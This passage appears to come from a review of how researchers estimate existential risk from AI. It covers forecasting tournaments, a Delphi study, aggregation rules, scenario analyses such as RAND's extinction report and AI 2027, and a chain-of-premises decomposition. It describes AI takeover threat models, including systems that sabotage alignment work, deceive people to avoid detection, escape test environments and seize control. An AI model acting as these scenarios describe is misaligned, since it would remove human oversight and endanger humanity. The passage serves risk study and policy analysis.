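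The 2022 tournament used a slightly different version. For dates after 2030, participants gave their own forecasts and separately predicted what the experts and superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal scores depended on those predictions, but the published probabilities of extinction by 2100 are medians of participants' own forecasts, which the scoring rewarded only indirectly. *The Extinction Tournament* (Alexander, 2023) notes that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, and that the organisers mostly had to trust people with good records to give their honest views.

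### What the forecasters predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for catastrophes caused by AI. A catastrophe here kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
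| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters', but it came from only 29 people. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

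Four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with careful Bayesian updating. They suspect that participants looked for evidence confirming their views when events were unlikely to embarrass them soon. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts has a more charitable explanation, however, because someone who expects AI to look manageable until it is suddenly far more capable than people would also make ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones.

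Participants with better reciprocal scores, which measure how well they predicted other participants' forecasts, were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a median probability of 0.088%, and the top fifth of experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. This pattern deserves little weight, because superforecasters scored better overall only by being better at predicting other superforecasters. Both groups predicted experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community who have discussed forecasts with each other for years, so they may simply know each other's views.

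The gap between the groups mattered less when FRI asked them how to allocate resources. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among existential risks.

### How the short-range AI questions turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about AI's performance on tests, and FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

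| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, but the superforecasters were further off. They had predicted an Olympiad gold medal in 2035, while the experts had predicted one in 2030. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress over the following 18 months the most, and AI experts less.

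The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. A crude application of Bayes' theorem, which treats the four results as independent, multiplies these ratios to get about 65. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups' views of AI progress should then favour the experts by 65 to 1. Three of the results are language model scores, which tend to improve together, so the true ratio is much lower, but it still favours the experts.

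Across the 38 questions, the experts and the other group were almost equally accurate. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed about extinction mainly because they expected different things to happen after advanced AI arrived. Superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress don't explain most of the gap. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or has a comparable effect on the world, arrives by 2070. Among superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters'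 before this assumption and six times afterwards. So even if the AI progress that surprised superforecasters in 2025 had persuaded all of them that AGI was certain by 2070, they would still have been much less worried than the experts.

The short-range results can't settle that question directly, because FRI found no meaningful correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-term risk.

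### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Alexander suspected that the tournament had failed to change minds because many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and a few months of discussing them alongside dozens of other questions was not enough. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a more intensive follow-up that FRI organised in April and May 2023. The follow-up was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

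FRI recruited 11 sceptics, who had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 people concerned about AI, who were likely to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants read background material, argued on an online forum, and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

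At the start, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. Eight weeks later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the discussions.

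Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the groups had not engaged with each other or understood each other's arguments. Both groups spent hours on the work and could summarise the opposing case well, which is evidence against this explanation.

Another possible explanation for the disagreement was that the two groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Participants gave their probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes, and Rosenberg and colleagues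 calculated that learning the answer would, in expectation, narrow the gap between a typical pair from opposite groups from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The gap would shrink so little partly because the sceptics put the chance of such a finding at only about 1%. The finding would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Multiplying that rise by its 1% chance gives an expected rise of less than 0.01 percentage points. This is a fair measure of how much they expected to learn, but an observer who thinks the finding likely should expect a much larger rise. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments for AI risk and wanted real demonstrations of dangerous abilities. The break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 was at least partly such a demonstration, although escaping a test environment does not meet all of the crux's requirements.

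The groups agreed more about the long run. This supports the third explanation, that they had different expectations about how AI and society's response to it would develop over many decades. Sceptics gave a 90% chance, and concerned participants 88%, that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would lead to at least one of several terrible outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. These estimates are close partly because the question covered a broader range of outcomes, but the groups' different expectations about timing also matter. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

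Rosenberg and colleagues also found support for their last explanation, a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the many species that died out after humans, who were more intelligent, arrived. It is hard to think of a forecasting question for 2030 that would show which starting point is better.

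FRI deliberately chose people who disagreed strongly, so the project doesn't show how a typical researcher would react to 80 hours of argument. But it makes lack of time a much less convincing explanation for the tournament's result. The groups' attitudes also differed less than their forecasts did. One sceptic said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

### A Delphi study of 24 risks

In the Delphi method, experts anonymously answer questions and give their reasons. The organisers then show everyone the combined answers and the reasons, and the experts may revise their answers. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague or defend an earlier answer to save face.

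Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They held rounds in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals, and participants judged the severity of only those they knew about.

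For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under *business as usual*, governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under *pragmatic mitigations*, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the mean probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity, plus AI misalignment.

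| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual. Five remained above 10% with mitigations, including environmental harm and the combined risk of inequality and unemployment. Participants judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to the risks, and governments and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for reducing them.

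These percentages are not estimates of existential risk, because "catastrophic" began at about a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy and privacy. In the 2022 tournament, a catastrophe had to kill about 800 million people, and AI experts gave it only a 0.35% chance by 2030. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their looser definition makes the two sets of results difficult to compare.

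The 18 risk estimates alone do not give the probability of at least one catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are related. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. But the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If the catastrophes all occurred in the same possible futures, the chance of at least one would be no higher than that of the most likely risk, about 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability, and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

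The paper lists several other limits. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with proven records, and worried people may have been more likely to volunteer. Each participant rated the risks in their own field, which they may take especially seriously. They disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes. In later rounds, the survey software filled in people's earlier answers, which saved them work but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. Experts whose numbers stayed the same through all three rounds may have considered the other arguments and rejected them, or may only have clicked through without reconsidering.

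### Combining the forecasts

Saeri and colleagues reported means, while FRI mainly reported medians for the tournament. Forecasters also commonly use the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability *p* has odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). To combine *n* forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the *n*th root and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose five forecasters give probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. Their odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. The geometric mean of these odds, the fifth root of their product, is about 0.0457, which converts to a probability of 0.0457 / 1.0457, or about 4.4%. The table compares this result with those from the other rules and shows what happens when one extreme forecast changes.

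| Rule | Original forecasts | Lowest is one in a million | Highest is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.2% | 17.2% | 23.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.4% | 1.1% | 6.1% |

If the least worried member of a five-person panel lowers their forecast from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by about three quarters. A single forecast of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for existential risk, where very low answers depend heavily on how the question is asked.

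The geometric mean of odds has the advantage of being consistent with Bayes' theorem, since organisers get the same answer whether they combine the forecasts before or after an update. If all five people see evidence that doubles their odds, the combined odds also double, and the combined probability rises from 4.4% to 8.4%. With a simple average, the order matters. Updating each forecast and then averaging gives 24%, but averaging first and then updating gives 29%. The results differ because the evidence should also increase trust in the person who said 60%, while a simple average gives everyone the same weight as before.

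No rule for combining forecasts is right in every case. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a good reason to combine forecasts in some way, but a weaker reason to use the median for extinction, where the choice of rule depends on how far to trust the highest answers, as it does in the AI Impacts survey.

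### Newer panels

A tournament gives one set of forecasts, which soon goes out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the panel's experts gave a 0.3% chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030, and a 2% chance by 2050.

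The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 0.35% and 5%. The later figures are no higher, even though AI had progressed faster than most people expected. One possible reason is that LEAP has different members. Another is that its question emphasised direct causes, which may have excluded some catastrophes that the earlier group counted. LEAP can give clearer evidence of how views change when it repeats a question to its own panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP first did this in its eighth round, with a 2025 question about AI's impact on society by 2040.

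LEAP's early results also illustrated a danger of asking people to predict other people's views. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, FRI had to revise its launch report because of an error over a question framed this way. Forecasters who expect 20% of a panel to choose a certain future are predicting the panel's answers, which doesn't mean they think that future has a 20% chance of happening.

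In September 2026, FRI launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which replaces the human panel with several leading AI models. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and gives probabilities with short reasons. The models also estimate how the risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. Because human forecasters get tired, FRI can ask the models about many more dates and levels of harm.

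In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. He says researchers still need to learn how quickly the forecasters' accuracy falls on other kinds of question, such as what would follow if a certain event occurred. Extinction by 2100 is even further from the questions on which the models have done well. Agreement among AI forecasters may also come from shared training data, as it may among the language models Kauk questioned.

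### The reasons and the number

Participants in the 2022 tournament discussed in some detail how an AI catastrophe might happen. Sceptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Others replied that an AI could use biological weapons or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. They also debated whether people would hand over critical systems for the sake of efficiency. But in its main questions FRI asked for the probability of the final outcome, not of these steps, so nobody can tell how much each argument contributed to the 0.38% or the 3%.

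A single percentage can also hide how little people know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a paper from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness. Its example is a die with a star on at least one side and at most four, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. CSET proposes reporting both the lower and upper limits, which it calls Belief and Plausibility. A minister who saw a wide gap between them would know that more research might help, which a single figure in the middle would not show.

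But even a well-chosen range would describe only the outcome. The Delphi participants thought pragmatic mitigations would reduce the chance of dangerous capabilities causing catastrophic harm from 21.5% to 12%. Saeri and colleagues described those mitigations briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They did not ask which safeguards would work. A government that accepted both percentages would still not know whether to restrict access to powerful models, monitor AI agents more closely or do something else.

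## Scenario analysis

A scenario describes a sequence of events leading from a starting point to an outcome. Its writer has to decide who acts, in what order, and why nobody stops them, whereas a forecaster can give extinction a 3% chance without settling how it would happen. Because a scenario spells out the steps, readers can dispute a particular one, and governments can look for steps they could prevent.

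### How analysts build a scenario

Analysts usually begin by choosing a few driving forces, the uncertain conditions likely to shape the outcome most. For AI, two candidates are how fast the technology improves and whether the leading states cooperate. Analysts then combine the possible values of each force. Two forces with two values each give four combinations, such as fast progress with rivalry, but twelve forces with four values each give 4<sup>12</sup>, or almost 17 million. Analysts therefore discard contradictory combinations and keep a handful that would call for different decisions.

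Analysts then write out the events for each remaining combination, asking at every stage what companies, governments and AI systems would do next. Finally, they look for warning signs that the world is moving towards a particular scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, gives two examples. Plans that assume slow progress would need revision once AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or once it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

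The standard a scenario must meet depends on its purpose. Planners who want to explore possible futures need scenarios that are plausible and serious, but not necessarily likely. Sarma and colleagues compare this with military planning for a crisis over Taiwan, which goes ahead without agreement on how probable the crisis is. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses scenarios this way. It describes four courses that AI development and governments' responses might take, and examines what would make each one viable, its main difficulties and what success would look like.

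A forecasting scenario has to match what will happen as closely as possible, so later events can count against it. Scenarios can also test claims about what is possible. If someone says that AI could never kill everyone, a single workable way for it to do so would refute the claim, even if it had a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, RAND used scenarios to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team of three, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, started from this hypothesis because they thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for AI to wipe them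 out.

The RAND team examined whether AI could kill every human being. They did not consider whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as sufficient. They studied nuclear weapons, pathogens, and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report's conclusion on each.

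| Means | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Existing arsenals could not reach or starve everyone | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Pathogens | Isolated communities would survive the first wave | The team could not rule extinction out |
| Geoengineering | AI would have to hide an enormous industrial effort | A true extinction threat, but AI's part in it is unclear |

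The main difficulty in causing extinction with nuclear weapons or pathogens is killing the last survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI using these methods would therefore have to keep hunting for survivors after society had collapsed. Enough greenhouse gas, by contrast, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and could not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to think AI could cause it.

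The starting hypothesis is therefore weaker than the reassuring verdict suggests. The report calls the geoengineering scenario a "potential falsification of our hypothesis". The hypothesis survives mainly because it includes the word "conclusively", and the team could not establish what AI would contribute. Even if the team had clearly failed to find a route in all three cases, one might still exist, because an AI far more capable than they are might use methods they had not considered.

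Examining each means separately also makes extinction look harder to cause than it may be. The report acknowledges that a capable attacker might combine several means, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A much smaller population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The most useful result is a list of four things an AI would need:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
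- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to get help and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, so they can also serve as warning signs. Evaluators can test how well a model deceives people, and governments can track how much infrastructure runs without staff. The objective is much harder to observe, since a system capable of deception could hide it.

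Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people value its likely benefits too much to give them up over an uncertain catastrophe. The scenarios don't support or undermine this position, which depends on how likely the catastrophe is and how much the benefits are worth. They do support Vermeer's other recommendations, because fewer nuclear weapons, tighter restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance would each make one of the routes harder for anyone to use.

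### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on public awareness of these dangers, objected that RAND had analysed the wrong sequence, because people who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. As an example, it cited the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's population of nine million.

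On this view, the first danger is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose actions matter. An AI might bring this about through force, propaganda or hired helpers. It could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

Without the time limit, three of RAND's four requirements would be easier to meet. An AI already in control would command the physical systems it needed. It would have less reason to hide, because nobody could stop it, and it could spend decades building machines to maintain itself before harming anyone. The fourth requirement, the objective, would be as demanding as before, but it might matter less. An AI that wanted land and energy for some other purpose could make it impossible for people to survive, even if it did not intend to kill them.

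RAND gives good reasons to think that killing everyone while people can still resist would be extremely difficult. The Observatory shows that humanity could go extinct in other ways, and RAND's test also leaves out permanent disempowerment. But the Observatory doesn't show that AI could take control. The invaders of the Netherlands already had an army in the country and could credibly threaten to bomb more cities. Their control lasted only five years, because powerful countries elsewhere defeated them. An AI would need control that no outside power could end, which is much harder to achieve than one surrender.

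RAND was open about how narrow its question was, so the objection weakens the reassurance readers may take from the answer more than it weakens the answer itself. A government that accepted every RAND finding would still need a separate analysis of how people might lose control of AI.

### AI 2027 as a forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, follows the order the Observatory describes. It is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Early in 2027, OpenBrain's AI systems come close to automating all programming, and China steals the leading model. The systems speed up AI research so much that superintelligence arrives within about a year. Signs then appear that the systems are sabotaging alignment work, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

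The scenario has two endings. If the committee chooses to race, the AI systems train their successors to share their goals rather than humanity's. They spread through government and industry, and by 2030 people have formal authority but little power. The AI systems then use a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. If the committee chooses to slow down, the company switches to a safer method of development, which works.

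The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the previous one. When they reached the end, they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy, unlike scenarios meant only to broaden planners' thinking.

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety, co-author Eli Lifland says the second ending was partly meant to stop readers from thinking the authors were certain of disaster. While writing it, they tried to find a good outcome that did not depend on solving alignment within a few months, but every version needed political developments they found unrealistic. This is evidence that the safe routes are narrow, although it may also reflect the limits of the authors' political imagination.

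Lifland also warns against writing a scenario by always choosing the most likely next step. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. The most likely outcome in any given month is that none occurs, so an author using this method will write two uneventful years. But the chance of at least one such event in 24 months is 1 − 0.97<sup>24</sup>, or about 52%. A realistic scenario should therefore include some unlikely events, even though critics can then attack each of them as far-fetched. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably had too few.

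### Grading and revising the forecast

*AI 2027* made many numerical predictions, so its accuracy could later be checked. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but scores on a leading programming test rose more slowly than expected. The overall estimate had risen to about 75% of the predicted pace by July 2026, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

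Their expectations about the future moved in both directions. AGI in this table means AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every task.

| Date | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| January 2024, at the first draft | Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 |
| April 2025, at publication | Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was 2035 |
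| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| November 2026 | Both expected AI able to replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 |

The early medians come from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published after several newspapers reported that it had pushed back its predicted date for the end of humanity. The newspapers had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median in the new one, and these can differ a lot. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027 and a smaller chance in every other year, 2027 is the most likely year, but AGI will still probably arrive later. The forecast dates had moved back, but by less than the headlines implied.

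AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the first shift back towards earlier dates. A larger shift followed in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

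At least on this measure, the story now matches events better than the authors' more cautious revisions did. But METR's estimate is rough, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate plausible. The graded predictions also cover things such as test scores, revenue and computing power, so they support the authors' understanding of how fast AI improves but provide little evidence about whether superintelligent systems would have hostile goals or whether governments would race.

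The model behind the scenario's dates has drawn criticism too. It used the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, and in one version each doubling of that length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, infinitely many doublings take 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months, so the task length becomes infinite after five years whether AI starts with tasks of one second or one day. One critic who examined the model in detail in 2025 argued that little evidence supported a curve with such drastic consequences. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted some of the critic's corrections and paid a $500 reward, but maintained that the errors did not overturn their main conclusion that AI might well surpass human programmers by 2027. Later events have strengthened that conclusion but have not shown that the original curve was well founded.

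### Collapse without a takeover

RAND's scenarios and the race ending of *AI 2027* both involve powerful AI that acts against humanity. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that such stories leave out a different kind of catastrophe. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or unrecoverable decline. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

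Kasirzadeh illustrates the second hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids, and governments have expanded surveillance, which further reduces trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to manage, and the scenario does not depend on any AI system seeking power.

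The analysis follows a disturbance as it begins, spreads through connected systems, grows through feedback, and possibly pushes the whole network past a threshold. A simple model shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose each failure causes an average of *r* further failures. If *r* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − *r*) failures in total, which is two if *r* is 0.5 and ten if *r* is 0.9. Once *r* reaches 1, the formula no longer gives a finite total, and failures can keep spreading until most of the network has failed. As *r* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, a society might experience only worse crises, but a further small increase could then be enough to cause collapse.

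Someone who prepared only for sudden takeovers would test individual AI systems for dangerous abilities. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, every system might pass those tests. The warning signs would instead include power grids taking longer to recover from attacks or citizens losing the ability to tell real evidence from forgeries. Kasirzadeh also argues that the accumulative view could reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about AI's present social harms, because reducing those harms might also prevent an existential catastrophe.

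The step from serious damage to *permanent* collapse is difficult to establish. Societies have rebuilt after wars and plagues, and RAND's point about scattered survivors also applies here. Kasirzadeh does not try to determine where the critical threshold lies, so the scenario explains how collapse could happen but does not show that AI's social harms would ever accumulate enough to cause it.

The two kinds of catastrophe can occur in one scenario. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people hand control to AI over several years, and it then suddenly kills them. A weakened society might hand over control more quickly, and analysts would miss this possibility if they sorted every scenario into one type or the other.

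### Which story researchers believe

Specialists do not agree on which scenario is most likely. A 2021 survey, answered by 75 of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received it, asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divide 100% probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. In one scenario, a superintelligent system takes over. In two others, taken from an essay by Paul Christiano, people gradually lose influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, or systems that seek influence eventually escape control. The remaining two were war and deliberate misuse.

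Respondents disagreed widely about how likely each of the five scenarios was, even though the median for each was between 10% and 12.5%. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario no more than 5%. They were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Respondents were still most concerned about misaligned AI taking control, and gave the three scenarios of this kind a median combined probability of 50%. But 69% had become less confident in the superintelligence scenario since entering the field, perhaps because they now expected another catastrophe to happen first.

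The organisers acknowledged that the scenarios were not cleanly separate. They had deliberately defined catastrophe broadly enough to include a future in which humanity fell permanently short of its potential because it used *too little* AI, and they conceded that the survey instructions should have made this clear. The survey also predates ChatGPT, so researchers may well divide their probability differently now. The answers don't measure the total risk, because someone who thinks catastrophe almost impossible could divide the 100% in the same way as someone who expects it.

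### Why detail persuades

Adding an event to a scenario can only lower the scenario's probability or leave it unchanged, because every event must happen for the scenario to come true. In this invented example, each step has at least a 50% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened.

| Event added to the story | Chance, given the earlier events | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
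| AI automates AI research by 2029 | 60% | 60% |
| A rival state steals the leading model | 50% | 30% |
| Developers keep racing despite warning signs | 60% | 18% |
| The resulting systems have goals that conflict with people's | 50% | 9% |
| Those systems take control | 50% | 4.5% |

Readers may find the complete story more believable than its first line alone, because the theft explains the race and the race explains the carelessness. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. In a 1982 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was both that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion and a suspension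 together cannot be more likely than a suspension alone.

Vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something definite to dispute. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues faced this trade-off throughout their work on *AI 2027*. They chose a specific set of goals for their fictional AI while giving it only about a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Lifland also said they had hoped a story would make the danger feel more real than an abstract argument. That is a reasonable aim for communication, but a story's vividness is not a reason to raise an estimate of the risk.

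The opposite mistake is to dismiss a danger because one scenario for it is improbable. If the theft in the table makes no difference to the later steps, leaving it out doubles the scenario's probability to 9%. Many other scenarios could also end in catastrophe. Ten mutually exclusive ones with a 2% chance each would give a 20% chance of catastrophe.

### No likelihoods and no complete list

Writing a scenario does not produce a probability for it. Vermeer's description of extinction as immensely challenging to bring about is compatible with a chance of one in a hundred or one in a billion. The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from numerical models, but the scenario as a whole has no calculated probability. Analysts who need one have to estimate it separately, for example by attaching probability distributions to the steps.

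Accurate probabilities for each scenario would give the total risk only if the scenarios covered every way a catastrophe could happen. Analysts can guarantee full coverage by sorting catastrophes with a yes-or-no question, such as whether an AI system intends the harm, but the two resulting categories are too broad to show which safeguard might help. If analysts break these categories into detailed scenarios, they lose the guarantee because they cannot list scenarios nobody has thought of.

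The 2021 survey suggests how much a published set of scenarios can leave out. The "other" option received a median of 20%, more than any of the five named scenarios. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had never appeared in public.

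## Chains of premises and fault trees

One way to estimate a scenario's probability is decomposition, which splits one hard estimate into several easier ones and combines them. Few people have any sense of how likely AI is to take power from humanity permanently, but they may know more about whether companies want AI that can plan, or whether safety tests would catch a dangerous system.

If events A, B and C must all happen, the rule is:

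P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

The words "given A" matter because A can make B more or less likely. Suppose 30% of days are wet, but rain comes in spells, so a wet day has a 60% chance of being followed by another. The chance of two wet days in a row is then 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. Multiplying 0.3 × 0.3 would give only 9%, because it treats the days as independent. Many disputes about decomposing AI risk are about how to adjust for this kind of dependence.

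### Six premises about power-seeking AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain of premises. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It concerns AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which Carlsmith calls APS systems. "Advanced" means that they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. "Planning" means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and "strategically aware" means that they understand the world well enough to see how gaining power would affect those plans.

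Power helps with almost any objective, so an APS system with a badly chosen objective might seek power that nobody meant it to have. Carlsmith contrasts this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup.

The six premises all concern the period up to 2070.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier ones | Chance of all so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
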